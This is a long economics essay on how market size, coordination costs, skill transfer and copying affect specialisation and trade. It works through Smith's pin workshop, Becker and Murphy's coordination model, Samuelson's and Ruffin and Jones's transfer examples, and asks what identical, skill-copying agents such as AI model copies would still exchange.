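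This result depends heavily on two limits the model puts on each agent. The total area under an agent's skill curve is fixed, so if the agent doubles the width of its skills, its ability at its core talent falls by about half. The curve also has only one peak, so no agent can be excellent at two distant kinds of work and poor at everything between them. Agents that could copy baking and sewing skills in full, without getting worse at either, would break both limits.

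Artis and colleagues argue that their description fits even general-purpose learning systems, because these are also better at some things than others. That seems likely, but a system with uneven abilities can still learn something new without losing what it already knows. The model's conclusion applies only to agents that have to give up some of one skill to gain another. Such agents would have a reason to become different from one another even if copying a skill took no time or effort.

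All three researchers work at Callosum, a London company, and they use the principle to recommend new designs for the computer systems that run large AI models. That is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, though it does not make them wrong. The model contains no owners or prices, and one procedure sets the skills of the whole group. It therefore addresses specialisation but does not show whether the agents would trade.

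## How does the number of agents limit specialisation?

Agents who start out identical can gain from dividing their work if each has to learn a trade. How finely they can divide it depends partly on how many there are. Adam Smith's best-known example is the pin workshop in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*. Making a pin took about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it and cutting it. Smith had seen ten men share these operations and make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty in a day, and perhaps not even one.

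That comparison exaggerates the benefit of dividing the work, because the lone man also lacks training. Smith's figures for nails isolate the effect of practice better. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day. One who made them regularly alongside other work could make 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work could make over 2,300.

The workshop had only ten men for eighteen operations, so some of them had to do two or three. With eight more men, each could have done just one. But there must also be enough buyers for the pins, since ten men would make over fourteen million in a year of 300 working days.

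In *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Smith argued that people can specialise only as far as they can exchange what they don't need themselves. He imagined a nail-maker in the remote Scottish Highlands who could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 a year. The people around him would buy fewer than 1,000 a year, so he would have less than one day's work. For the same reason, a country carpenter also made cabinets, wheels, ploughs and carts. A porter could find enough work only in a large town.

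Smith's figures show that practice saves more time when more nails are needed. A smith who makes 250 nails a day needs four days to make 1,000, while a practised nail-maker needs less than half a day. Nobody would spend years learning to make nails to save a district three and a half days of work a year. But to make 300,000 nails, the smith would need 1,200 days and the nail-maker about 130, a saving of more than 1,000 days.

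A market can also grow without new people if transport improves. Smith estimated that six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty wagons and 400 horses. William Playfair, who edited an 1805 edition of The Wealth of Nations, thought each wagon could carry twice as much as Smith had assumed, but even then the ship would need far fewer men. Smith therefore expected industries to subdivide their work first on coasts and navigable rivers, and only later inland.

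### When an industry grows

Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, pointed out a difficulty with Smith's argument. If a bigger firm can always divide its work further and so produce more cheaply, the biggest firm should drive out its rivals and most industries should be monopolies. But many important industries are competitive.

Stigler treated a firm as a collection of separate functions, such as storing materials, making parts and selling the product. Some of these get cheaper per unit as their scale grows, while others get more expensive. The ones that get more expensive keep the firm from growing large enough to take over the industry. The firm could buy the functions that get cheaper with scale from a specialist, but a small industry may not have enough work to keep a specialist in business. When the industry grows large enough to support one,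 firms hand the function over. The specialist may have no competitors at first, but it cannot charge more than it would cost its customers to do the work themselves.

Stigler expected firms to take functions back when an industry declined. American cotton mills once built and repaired machines in their own workshops. Specialised machinery firms later took over this work and gradually gave up sidelines such as locomotives and machine tools. When the cotton textile market shrank in the 1920s, these firms branched out again into products such as paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators.

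He admitted that he had no conclusive data on the general trend. The share of American multi-plant manufacturing companies in which one plant supplied another fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937. This fits his theory, but multi-plant companies had probably become more important meanwhile, so firms that supplied themselves may still have produced a growing share of total output. He also noted that price controls and cartels can push firms to make their own materials even in a growing industry.

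*Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, which turns Stigler's argument into a formal model, shows that the need to coordinate is another obstacle, so firms may fail to hand over a function even when doing so would be efficient. For example, a specialist might not open until firms agree to close their own workshops, and the firms might not close them until the specialist has opened.

### The cost of working together

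Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that coordination costs usually limit specialisation before the size of the market does, so adding workers does not always let them divide their work more finely. Coordination costs are the time and resources spent fitting together the work of several agents. Some of them, called agency costs, arise because people want different things. In a large team, each member gets a small share of the output and so has more reason to shirk. Someone whose task is essential can also demand a larger share by threatening not to do it. Even people who want the same things can misunderstand one another, and this becomes more likely as the number of specialists grows.

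In Becker and Murphy's model, workers start out identical, and a team has to complete a very large number of tasks to make its product. A team can be one firm or several firms that buy from one another. Its workers divide the tasks equally, so doubling the team halves each worker's number of tasks and doubles the time available for each one. Workers spend part of that time learning the task better, so they also produce more per hour. Output per worker therefore rises with the size of the team. If coordination were free, everyone in the market should join a single team.

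A simple case with invented numbers shows how the cost changes this. Suppose output per worker is 10 times the square root of *n*, and coordination costs each worker *k* times *n*. The net output per worker is then

10√*n* − *kn*

Adding one more person to a large team raises output per worker by about 5/√*n* and cost per worker by *k*. The team should grow until the two increases are equal, at *n* = 25/*k*². If *k* is 0.2, the best team size is 625 workers. If *k* is 0.1, it is 2,500.

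| Workers in the team | Output per worker before costs | Net output if *k* is 0.2 | Net output if *k* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 625 | 250 | 125 | 187.5 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0 | 250 |

Halving the cost of coordination makes the best team size four times as large and doubles the most each worker can produce after costs. At the lower cost, the best team size is 2,500, but at the higher cost, coordination would use up everything a team of that size produced.

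The factor of four depends on the formula. If the cost per worker rose with the square of the team's size, halving that cost would make the best team only about 60% larger.

The formula also covers Smith's case. In a market with 300 workers, the best team size would be more than 300 for both values of *k*, so the number of workers would limit specialisation. But with 10,000 workers and a *k* of 0.2, the market would have sixteen teams of 625. Another 10,000 workers would form sixteen more teams, and nobody would specialise any further.

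More knowledge has a similar effect to lower coordination costs. If a discovery doubled the 10 in the formula to 20, the best team would again be four times as large. Becker and Murphy think growing knowledge and falling coordination costs explain more of the historical rise in specialisation than growing markets do. They estimate that at most 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians in recent years.

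### Specialists with the same skills

Becker and Murphy's main evidence against Smith is that a large city has many people with essentially the same specialised skills, such as psychiatrists and copy editors. If the size of the market were the limit, these people could each specialise in something narrower. Most paediatricians do not specialise in a single disease. Becker and Murphy explain that parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so if each paediatrician treated only one disease, parents would have to take the child to several doctors, who would have to coordinate the treatment. Paediatricians do specialise in diseases that take a great deal of knowledge to treat, such as cancer.

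They raise the same objection to the pin workshop. England had several pin factories, which could have merged and divided the work further. If merging would have cost more than it gained, coordination costs limited the division of labour. They also think Stigler failed to explain why a small industry cannot support a specialist. A firm could be the only supplier of one function and stay busy by competing with other firms in a second.

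They acknowledge that these examples are open to other interpretations. The copy editors may differ in quality, and the pin factories may have served separate local markets. It is also hard to tell the two theories apart by comparing cities with villages, because a city has more customers and also makes it easier for specialists to work together.

People may also have identical jobs because their task can't usefully be divided any further. Becker and Murphy assume that workers can always divide a task into smaller ones. But if making a pin has only eighteen useful steps, a workshop of 36 people will have two at each step, however easy it is to coordinate them.

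### Doctors and lawyers

Comparing places of different sizes can at least test whether people specialise more in larger markets. Baumgardner (1988), in *Physicians' Services and the Division of Labor across Local Markets*, found that American general practitioners performed a narrower range of procedures in counties with more people, and also in counties with more elderly residents. The second finding suggests that the amount of medical work matters as well as the number of people, although older patients may also need different kinds of care.

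In a theoretical paper from the same year, *The Division of Labor, Local Markets, and Worker Organization*, Baumgardner found that adding producers to a local market increases specialisation if they cooperate but may reduce it if they don't.

*Specialization, Firms, and Markets* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2009) uses more detailed data on lawyers. In 1992, the US Census Bureau asked law offices how many of their lawyers worked mainly in each of thirteen fields, such as tax, insurance or criminal law. The full sample covers 26,151 offices and about half of all American lawyers in private practice.

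Lawyers in a big city may specialise because their clients have unusual problems rather than because there are more clients. To reduce this problem, Garicano and Hubbard based their main test on 6,032 offices in small and fairly isolated counties, the largest of which had about 212,000 employees. They also adjusted for each county's mix of industries and the size of its businesses. After these adjustments, the share of revenue from individual clients did not vary significantly with county size, which suggests that the remaining differences between counties were mostly in the amount of legal work.

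When one county had twice as many employees as another, the share of its lawyers who specialised was 9.5 percentage points higher. The share who worked in firms that covered only one field was 4.6 points higher. So about half of the extra division of labour was between firms, and the rest was between colleagues in the same firm.

The share of the extra specialisation that was between firms varied with the type of law. It was about 14% in fields such as corporate and tax law, where lawyers mostly help businesses to plan and draft agreements, 41% in insurance and in defending businesses against negligence claims, and 66% in fields that mainly serve individuals, such as criminal and family law.

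One explanation is that a company planning a deal often doesn't know which areas of law it involves, and needs a lawyer who will pass parts of the work to others. Partners who share their revenue have less reason to keep work a colleague could do better. Garicano and Hubbard found considerable support for this explanation, but thought they would need direct evidence on referrals to confirm it.

Specialisation also rose with market size when large cities were included, though more slowly. The share of specialists was then about 6 percentage points higher in a county with twice as many employees. The relationship was similar among large markets alone, where each field already had many lawyers. That seems to count against Becker and Murphy, who would not expect more lawyers to matter at that point. But larger cities may also have more varied legal problems, or make it easier for lawyers to work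 together.

Meltzer and Chung's *Coordination, Switching Costs, and the Division of Labor in General Medicine* gives more direct support for the importance of coordination. It studies why American hospitals increasingly use doctors who treat only hospital patients. Family doctors used to care for their patients both in and out of hospital. Dividing the work saves them from switching between the two settings, but requires two doctors to coordinate a patient's care. Meltzer and Chung report strong support for a model that weighs the burden of switching against the burden of coordination.

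### Many workers with one owner

Specialisation therefore depends partly on having many agents, but trade does not. Two people are enough to trade, as in Ricardo's example of the hatter and the shoemaker. Fine specialisation requires many workers, since two people cannot divide eighteen operations between eighteen specialists. It also requires enough work to keep them busy and a low enough cost of coordinating them.

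None of this requires the workers to trade with one another. The Highland nail-maker would have been just as idle on a large estate that made its own nails and needed only 1,000 a year. In the pin workshop, the man who drew out the wire did not sell it to the man who straightened it. Birmingham's gun trade in the 1860s, which Stigler also describes, had a similarly fine division of labour, but separate businesses made the barrels, locks and triggers and sold them to a master gun-maker, who often owned only a warehouse and gave the parts to a series of specialists to assemble.

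A company running a thousand copies of an AI model would resemble the pin workshop, with many workers but only one owner to trade with outsiders. But in Becker and Murphy's model, copies that already had every skill they needed would gain nothing from dividing the work, like the agents who could all bake and sew. If larger teams also lost more output to coordination, a team of one would be best. The company could still run a thousand copies to get more work done, but each copy would do whole jobs by itself.

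## What happens to trade when a skill is passed on?

A hundred identical agents lost most of their reason to specialise in baking or sewing when they could copy skills for free. People can't copy skills this way, and those who have a skill may not want to share it.

### Why human skills move slowly

People often can't write down what they know. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's example of swimmers, who stay afloat partly because they never empty their lungs completely. Most swimmers probably don't know they do this, so they can't explain it to a beginner. Polanyi thought that skills of this kind pass only by example, from master to apprentice.

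Experts may also not know which of the things they do matter. In the 1970s, a scientist told an interviewer that another laboratory's gravity-wave detector was hard to copy because success might depend on how a colleague had glued on the sensors. The colleague might forget to mention that his technician always weighed them down with a copy of *Physical Review*.

To pick up a skill, the learner needs to know a good deal already. An artist who wants to make pictures with fractals gets little help from software for mathematicians until she learns some of the mathematics or somebody rewrites the program for her. Firms and countries have the same problem. Von Hippel cites research on farming, which found that places with no research of their own borrowed little knowledge from elsewhere.

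The owner of a skill may also charge for it or refuse to share it. Von Hippel counts this as another cause of stickiness because it raises the cost to the learner.

In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) measured the cost of transfer when the owner is willing, using 26 projects in which companies moved a manufacturing technology from one country to another. He counted the cost of passing on and absorbing know-how such as production procedures and quality control, but excluded know-how already contained in the machines and blueprints. Von Hippel reports that this cost averaged 19% of a project's total and ranged from 2% to 59%. The true cost may be higher, because companies probably never started the transfers that looked too expensive. Trade theorists nevertheless usually assume that transfer is free, according to *Technology Transfer and North–South*.

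Skills move slowly even inside a single company. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, analysed 122 attempts to spread a superior practice from one part of a company to another. He found that the main barriers were the learners' lack of prior knowledge, uncertainty about why the practice worked, and a difficult relationship between the two units. Managers tended to blame a lack of motivation instead. He also mentions that one unit of a firm quite often performs twice as well as a comparable unit.

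### A better way to cut footballs

Motivation mattered more in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes about 40% of the world's footballs. The usual design has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014) describe a die they invented that gets more pentagons out of each sheet. They estimated that it would lower total costs by about 1%, in an industry with an average profit margin of 8%.

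Thirty-five firms received the die for free. Fifteen months later, only five of them had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. But the die clearly worked, since one of the city's largest firms, which had not been given one, bought 32.

The cutters were the main obstacle. More than 90% of firms paid them by the piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they were learning, so they would earn less while the owner kept the savings on leather. Some workers told owners that the die wasn't worth using. The firm that bought 32 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus.

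Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment. At 15 firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages each if they could show the owner that they had mastered the die. Five of the 13 firms in this group that had not yet adopted the die now did so. Another 13 non-adopters received only a reminder, and none of them adopted it during the experiment. One did so within a year, according to *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER. The two bonuses came to $270, while the die would have saved the median firm an estimated $493 a month.

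The numbers of firms are small, but Atkin and colleagues assigned the bonuses at random, so the pay scheme is a convincing explanation. The study need not contradict Szulanski's. A new die is easy to understand, so a lack of knowledge was unlikely to hold the cutters back, but willing learners can still fail when a practice is complicated.

### Three lessons for England

Suppose that, in Ricardo's example, Portugal teaches England its method for making cloth, wine or both, and that the teaching costs nothing. Each country still wants one unit of each good, and Portugal still needs 90 workers to make the cloth and 80 to make the wine.

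| Methods England learns | English workers for cloth | English workers for wine | Total workers without trade | Total workers with trade | Saving from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 120 | 390 | 360 | 30 |
| Cloth and wine | 90 | 80 | 340 | 340 | 0 |
| Cloth only | 90 | 120 | 380 | 340 | 40 |
| Wine only | 100 | 80 | 350 | 340 | 10 |

If England learns both methods, each good takes the same number of workers in both countries, so they gain nothing from trade. But together they are better off than when they traded, because they now need 340 workers instead of 360. The gains from trade can therefore fall because producers have become better at making things for themselves.

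If England learns only the cloth method, trade becomes more valuable. England already had the comparative advantage in cloth, and it now gives up 0.75 units of wine to make a unit of cloth, down from 0.83. Portugal still gives up about 1.13, so the gap between the two countries widens and the saving from trade rises from 30 workers to 40.

If England learns only the wine method, the countries should swap roles, with England making the wine and Portugal the cloth, because England now gives up 1.25 units of wine to make a unit of cloth, more than Portugal does. They can no longer trade one unit for one, because Portugal will want more than 1.13 units of wine for each unit of cloth.

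The total with trade is 340 after every lesson, because each good is then made by the Portuguese method, whichever country makes it. The countries can reach this total by sharing one method and trading, or by sharing both and not trading. If teaching is expensive, it makes sense to teach England one method and let it buy the other good. If shipping is expensive, it may be better to teach both.

Passing on a skill ends trade only when it leaves both sides needing labour for the two goods in the same ratio, and this can happen before the learner has caught up. If England learned enough to make cloth with 99 workers and wine with 88, it would still need 10% more labour than Portugal for each, but the ratio of cloth labour to wine labour would be the same in both countries.

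### The teacher can lose

When the countries trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, Portugal needs 160 workers and England needs 200. After England learns Portugal's methods for making both goods, each country needs 170. England saves 30 workers, but Portugal needs ten more than before because it no longer saves labour by trading, even though it is as skilled as it was.

Portugal's loss is limited because it can always go back to making both goods for itself, as it does here. But even a loss of ten workers gives it a reason not to share its methods. That reason would disappear if one landlord owned both countries and cared only about the total. He would teach England and save 20 workers. Joan would teach Piet to cook faster for the same reason, since they share their meals.

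Samuelson (2004) applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*. He objected to economists who claimed that freer trade must benefit some Americans more than it hurt others. In the *New York Times* report *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy*, Lohr (2004) named Alan Greenspan, Gregory Mankiw and Jagdish Bhagwati as Samuelson's main targets.

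In Samuelson's example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American can make two units of good 1 or half a unit of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 or 0.2. People spend half their income on each good, and Samuelson measures a country's real income by multiplying the amounts it consumes of the two goods and taking the square root. These are the incomes per head that follow from his figures:

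| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Trade, after China becomes 4 times better at good 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Trade allowed, after China instead becomes 16 times better at good 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When China gets better at making good 2, which it exports, Americans can buy their imports more cheaply. But if a Chinese worker becomes able to make 0.8 units of good 1, which Americans export, good 1 is then four times as easy to make as good 2 in both countries, and trade stops. Americans lose all their gains from trade, although they are still two and a half times as productive as the Chinese at both goods. China gains the same amount from either improvement, so it has no reason of its own to choose the one that helps Americans.

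Samuelson called this example overdramatic and added a milder one with a third good, which both countries make at first. China doubles its productivity in that good, and the United States then imports it instead of making it. American income falls by about 21%, even though the countries now trade more.

He did not recommend tariffs, which he thought would often make the damage worse. He wrote that if trade ever ended because nobody could gain from it, humanity should welcome this, even if the place that had been the most productive ended up somewhat worse off. He noted that trade had so far grown faster than world output.

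Econlib (2004) pointed its readers to a reply by Bhagwati, Arvind Panagariya and T. N. Srinivasan, who argued that buying services from abroad is ordinary trade and brings the ordinary gains. This is compatible with Samuelson's arithmetic. In his account, Americans lose because the Chinese have learned something, and refusing to trade with them would not reverse that. In the example with three goods, refusing to trade would make Americans poorer still. The disagreement is mostly about how often, and by how much, foreigners catch up in exactly the goods that a rich country exports, which an invented example can't settle.

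### Giving away the best method

In Samuelson's two-good example, China's progress stops at the worst possible point for the United States. If Chinese workers had caught up completely in good 1, making two units each as American workers do, the countries would have swapped roles, as England and Portugal did after the wine lesson. The United States would export good 2, and its income per head would be about 0.79, less than before China improved but well above the 0.5 it gets when the cost ratios match.

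In *International Technology Transfer*, Ruffin and Jones (2007) asked whether a country could end up richer after giving away the method for making its main export. In their example, the home country has 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of either good. The foreign country has 480 workers, and needs six to make a unit of good 1 and four to make a unit of good 2. People again spend half their income on each good.

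| | Home consumption of good 1 | Home consumption of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 50 |
| Trade | 50 | 60 |
| Trade, after home gives away its method for good 1 | 200 | 50 |

Home's industry for good 1 disappears, and all its workers move to good 2. But the foreigners now make good 1 so efficiently that home can buy four units of it with one unit of good 2. Home gives up ten units of good 2 and gets 150 more of good 1, and the foreign country gains as well.

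This works because home is also much better than the foreigners at its second-best product. Ruffin and Jones found that home gains from the gift, whatever the sizes of the two countries, if its lead in the second-best good is greater than the square root of its lead in the best one. In their example, home's lead is six in its best good and four in its second-best. Four is well above the square root of six, which is about 2.4, so home gains.

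Portugal's lead is a factor of 1.5 in wine and 1.11 in cloth. Because 1.11 is less than the square root of 1.5, which is about 1.22, Portugal can't count on a gain from giving away its wine method. If England has 220 workers and Portugal 170, their formula gives Portugal a loss of about 2%. But if England had only 200 workers, Portugal would gain about 2%. A smaller England makes less cloth, so each unit of cloth trades for more wine before the gift, and Portugal has less to lose from a change of roles. *The technology transfer paradox* (Jones and Ruffin, 2008) extended the result to any finite number of goods. If people spend equally on all of them, there are always some relative country sizes at which the giver gains.

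It is much safer for a country to give away the method for a good it imports. Ruffin and Jones show that the giver always benefits, because its supplier gets better at making what it buys. Portugal should therefore gain from teaching England the cloth method. At a price of 0.9 units of wine for a unit of cloth, Portugal would need only 152 workers, and England would need 190. But if the price fell below about 0.82, England would need more than the 200 workers it used before it learned the method. Ruffin and Jones, like Samuelson, point out that a country can become poorer in this way if buyers want little more of its export when it gets cheaper.

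Ruffin and Jones treat a skill as a set of blueprints that anybody can use, and assume that workers can easily change industries. They also ignore the effect on invention, though companies might spend less on developing new methods if they expected to lose every one to foreigners. Their results show that giving a skill away can benefit the giver, but don't give us reason to expect that it usually will.

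### Selling a skill

Portugal could also charge England for lessons. If England learns both methods, it saves 30 workers a year and Portugal loses ten, so any yearly payment worth between ten and 30 workers' output would leave both countries better off. Suppose they agree on 20. England then needs 190 workers, 170 to supply itself and 20 to make the goods it sends to Portugal, and Portugal needs only 150. Selling a skill is itself a trade, with a range of prices both sides would accept, as there is for cloth and wine. Here the countries stop trading cloth for wine and trade goods for knowledge instead.

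Knowledge is hard to sell, however. England could stop paying as soon as it had learned the methods, or teach them to Spain for less. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962, in a passage that von Hippel quotes, that without special legal protection the owner of information can't simply sell it on the open market, because a single buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost.

A patent provides that protection. It lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention for a limited number of years, in return for publishing how it works. The inventor can also sell licences to use it. Anyone can read the patent, but only the inventor and licence holders may use the method, so their costs stay lower than other people's. This difference in permission affects trade in the same way as a difference in ability. If Portugal held a patent on its cloth method and refused to license it, England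 would still need 100 workers for a unit of cloth, however well its weavers understood the method.

Secrecy keeps others from learning a skill. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes how firms protect much of their engineering know-how as trade secrets. Engineers who need this knowledge usually can't find it in print, so they have to develop it themselves or ask other specialists, who may work for a competitor. Secrets can leak through these conversations, but a secret has no expiry date, and its owner never has to explain it to anyone.

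The owner of a skill that is hard to learn needs less legal protection, because imitators have to go through the slow learning that von Hippel and Szulanski describe. Where copying is nearly free, as it is with the weights of an AI model, a difference between producers can last only if the owner can prevent copying. Gietelink Oldenziel's condition refers to a limited ability to transfer skills, but separate owners may still differ and trade when that ability is unlimited, because one of them can refuse to pass its skill on.

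## What would agents still exchange if every skill could be copied for free?

Yudkowsky did not name the two further powers that people who can download any skill would need to produce a modern quantity of goods without trade. Readers replied with dozens of guesses, many of which overlap. They come down to about seven reasons that would remain if all agents had the same skills:

| Reason | What separate owners would do | What a single owner would do |
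|---|---|---|
| 1. Unequal holdings | Trade what each has plenty of | Move goods or workers |
| 2. Falling value and differing tastes | Swap | Give goods to whoever values them most |
| 3. Plant that needs a large scale | Buy each other's products | Build each plant once and ship its output |
| 4. Distance | Buy from people on the spot | Post agents in different places and carry the goods |
| 5. Risk | Insure each other | Pool the harvests |
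| 6. Skills nobody has yet | Pay for research | Assign the research and copy the results |
| 7. Private information | Sell it or bet on it | Pass it on |

None of the reasons in the table requires trade, because a single owner could deal with them all. They make it worth moving goods, workers or information, but moving them becomes trade only when separate owners each want something in return.

Yudkowsky was asking how people could produce so much, and tastes mostly affect who gets the goods, so he probably wasn't thinking of them. Large industrial plant seems a better guess.

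### Unequal holdings

Suppose two villages know the same methods. A sack of grain needs three plots of land and one worker, and a roll of cloth needs one plot and three workers. The first village has 300 plots and 100 workers, and the second has 100 plots and 300 workers. Each village wants as many sacks of grain as rolls of cloth.

Alone, each village can make only 25 sacks of grain and 25 rolls of cloth, because the first runs out of workers with 200 plots unused and the second runs out of land with 200 workers idle. If the first makes only grain and the second only cloth, they produce 100 sacks and 100 rolls, and after trading each village has 50 sacks and 50 rolls.

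The Swedish economists Eli Heckscher and Bertil Ohlin argued that a country exports goods that make heavy use of whatever it has in abundance. The standard version of their theory assumes that every country knows the same methods, so differences in skill play no part. The same reasoning applies to minerals, machines and computing power.

This is a counterexample to the stronger version of Gietelink Oldenziel's claim, that trade matters only where agents cannot easily pass on their skills. Trade doubles what the villages consume even though they have nothing left to teach each other.

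If one person owned both villages, she could have grain and cloth carried between them, or she could send 200 workers from the second village to the first. The first village would then have 300 plots and 300 workers and could make 75 sacks of grain and 75 rolls of cloth. The second would have 100 plots and 100 workers and could make 25 sacks and 25 rolls. The total would again be 100 sacks and 100 rolls, with no trade or specialisation between the villages.

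### Falling value

Even if everyone likes everything equally, as Yudkowsky assumed, people may still swap goods. One reader pointed out that most people value a first orange more than a ninety-ninth apple.

For example, suppose two people have identical tastes, and each person's satisfaction is the square root of the number of apples they have plus the square root of the number of oranges. One has 100 apples and the other has 100 oranges, so each has a satisfaction of 10. If they swap 50 apples for 50 oranges, each reaches about 14. They would gain nothing only if every extra piece of fruit added the same satisfaction, however many they already had.

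A parent who owned all the fruit could get the same result as a swap by handing it out. If tastes also differ, the parent has to find out who likes what, while two owners who swap each need to know only their own tastes. Someone who owned machines that don't want anything would have no reason to share fruit among them.

### Plant that needs a large scale

Trade can also help countries with the same tastes, methods and resources, as Krugman (1980), in *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade*, showed. The cause is increasing returns, which means that the cost per unit falls as output rises. In his model, the labour needed to make *x* units of a product is

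α + β*x*

where α is a fixed amount that a firm needs however little it makes, and β is the labour for each unit. Each firm makes a slightly different product, so it can charge more than the cost of one extra unit, by a factor of 1/θ. The number θ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that people care more about variety. New firms enter until this margin only just covers the fixed cost. A country with *L* workers then makes

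*n* = *L*(1 − θ)/α

products. With 1,000 workers, an α of 10 and a θ of 0.5, it makes 50 products, with 20 workers on each. If each unit takes a hundredth of a worker's time, a firm makes 1,000 units, enough for one per person.

When this country starts trading with an identical one, the two together make 100 different products. Each person now gets half a unit of every product, so nobody consumes more in total. But satisfaction rises from 50 to about 71, because in the model it is the sum of the square roots of the amounts consumed (in general, each amount is raised to the power θ). People in each country spend half their income on imports.

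The model determines how much the countries trade but not which country makes which product. Trade also leaves each firm's output unchanged in the model, a result Krugman called unsatisfactory. In his slightly different model from 1979, trade increased both the scale of production and the variety of products. In a later survey, Krugman concluded that some of the basic results depend little on how firms compete.

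Free copying would weaken this reason for trade if α were mostly the cost of designing a product. The countries could then pay for each design once, share it, and make everything at home. But if α were the cost of a furnace or a mould, a country that knew how to use one would still have to build it. A single owner of both countries would still build one furnace for each product and ship the output, so the factories would specialise without trading.

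### Distance

Without Yudkowsky's teleporters, people with the same skills still save time by staying in different places. Suppose ten people live on the coast and ten live inland, three hours' walk away. Everyone wants a fish and a loaf each day. A fish takes an hour to catch on the coast, and a loaf takes an hour to bake inland, where the mill is.

If all twenty people make the round trip themselves, they spend 160 hours a day working and walking. If the people on the coast catch all the fish, those inland bake all the bread, and one person carries the goods between them, they spend 46 hours. A single owner could save the same 114 hours by assigning people the same jobs. Teleporters would remove the walking, but people might still have to queue for a small mill, so the right to use it would be worth something.

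Distance and increasing returns can together determine where firms make things. Krugman found that when goods are costly to ship, a country tends to export the kinds of product for which it has a relatively large home market. A firm saves by making the product in one place, and saves on shipping if that place is near most of its buyers. He expected that without increasing returns, strong home demand would make a country more likely to import the product.

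### Bad harvests

Two farms with the same soil and equally good farmers can still have different luck. Suppose each harvests 12 sacks in a good year and 4 in a bad one, with equal chances, and needs 6 to get through the winter. Alone, a farm falls short in half of all years. If the two share their grain equally and their harvests are independent, they fall short only when both have a bad year, which happens a quarter of the time. Sharing doesn't help if both farms always have their bad years together.

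When two farms have separate owners, the farmers exchange promises to share grain from their good years. They have to agree before the harvest, because afterwards the one with the better harvest has no reason to hand anything over. Someone who owns both farms needs no promise and can move grain between them after the harvest. Storing grain from good years would reduce the need to share, whoever owned the farms.

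### Skills nobody has yet

Agents can't copy a skill until one of them has learned it. Suppose a better way of baking takes 200 hours to discover and would then save each of a hundred agents five hours. Someone who owned all the agents would have one of them discover it and copy the skill to the rest, spending 200 hours to save 500.

A separate agent working only for itself would spend 200 hours finding the method and save five. If the other 99 each gave it three hours of work in return for the method, it would gain 102 hours overall, and each of the others would gain two. But if they can copy the method freely, they have no reason to offer anything afterwards, so nobody may bother to look for it. The owners would have to contribute towards the 200 hours in advance or rely on patents or secrecy.

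Identical agents also have a reason to divide up research. If there are ten methods to find, they should look for different ones. They specialise only while they search, because once one agent finds a method, all the others can copy it.

### Betting on private information

Agents with the same skills can still know different facts. A farmer on a hill might see a crop disease spreading towards the valley. If one person owned all the farms, that owner would want her to warn the farmers there. If she owned her own farm, she could try to sell them the warning, though it's hard to show buyers what a warning is worth without giving it away. She could also keep quiet and buy grain before the price rises.

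Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether a grain trader with a private report on the crop should use it to speculate. They proved that private information gives people no reason to trade if four conditions hold. People must already have made every trade that suits them for other reasons, such as insurance. They must not enjoy risk. They must agree on how likely each report would be if the harvest were good and if it were bad. Finally, it must be common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

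Under these conditions, the farmer's only reason to buy grain is that she expects to profit at the seller's expense. If the seller agrees to the trade, that is evidence that he knows something too. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrated the reasoning with a one-dollar bet. The first player wins if A happens, and the second wins if B happens. The outcome is related to a hidden number from one to five, and each player gets only partial information about that number. The middle columns show how often each combination of number and outcome occurs in 100 cases.

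| Hidden number | Outcome A | Outcome B | What the first player learns | What the second player learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the number is 3. The first player knows it is 3 or 4 and gives A a probability of two-thirds. The second knows it is 2 or 3 and gives B a probability of two-thirds. If they reason no further, both accept the bet.

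But the first player can work out when the second would refuse. If the number is 5, the first player knows it and refuses, because B is then four times as likely as A. So if the second player learns "4 or 5" and the first is willing to bet, the number must be 4. The second player would then probably lose, so should refuse. When the first player learns "3 or 4", the bet can therefore go ahead only if the number is 3. The chances are then even, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline. The second player can reach the same conclusion by starting from the number 1.

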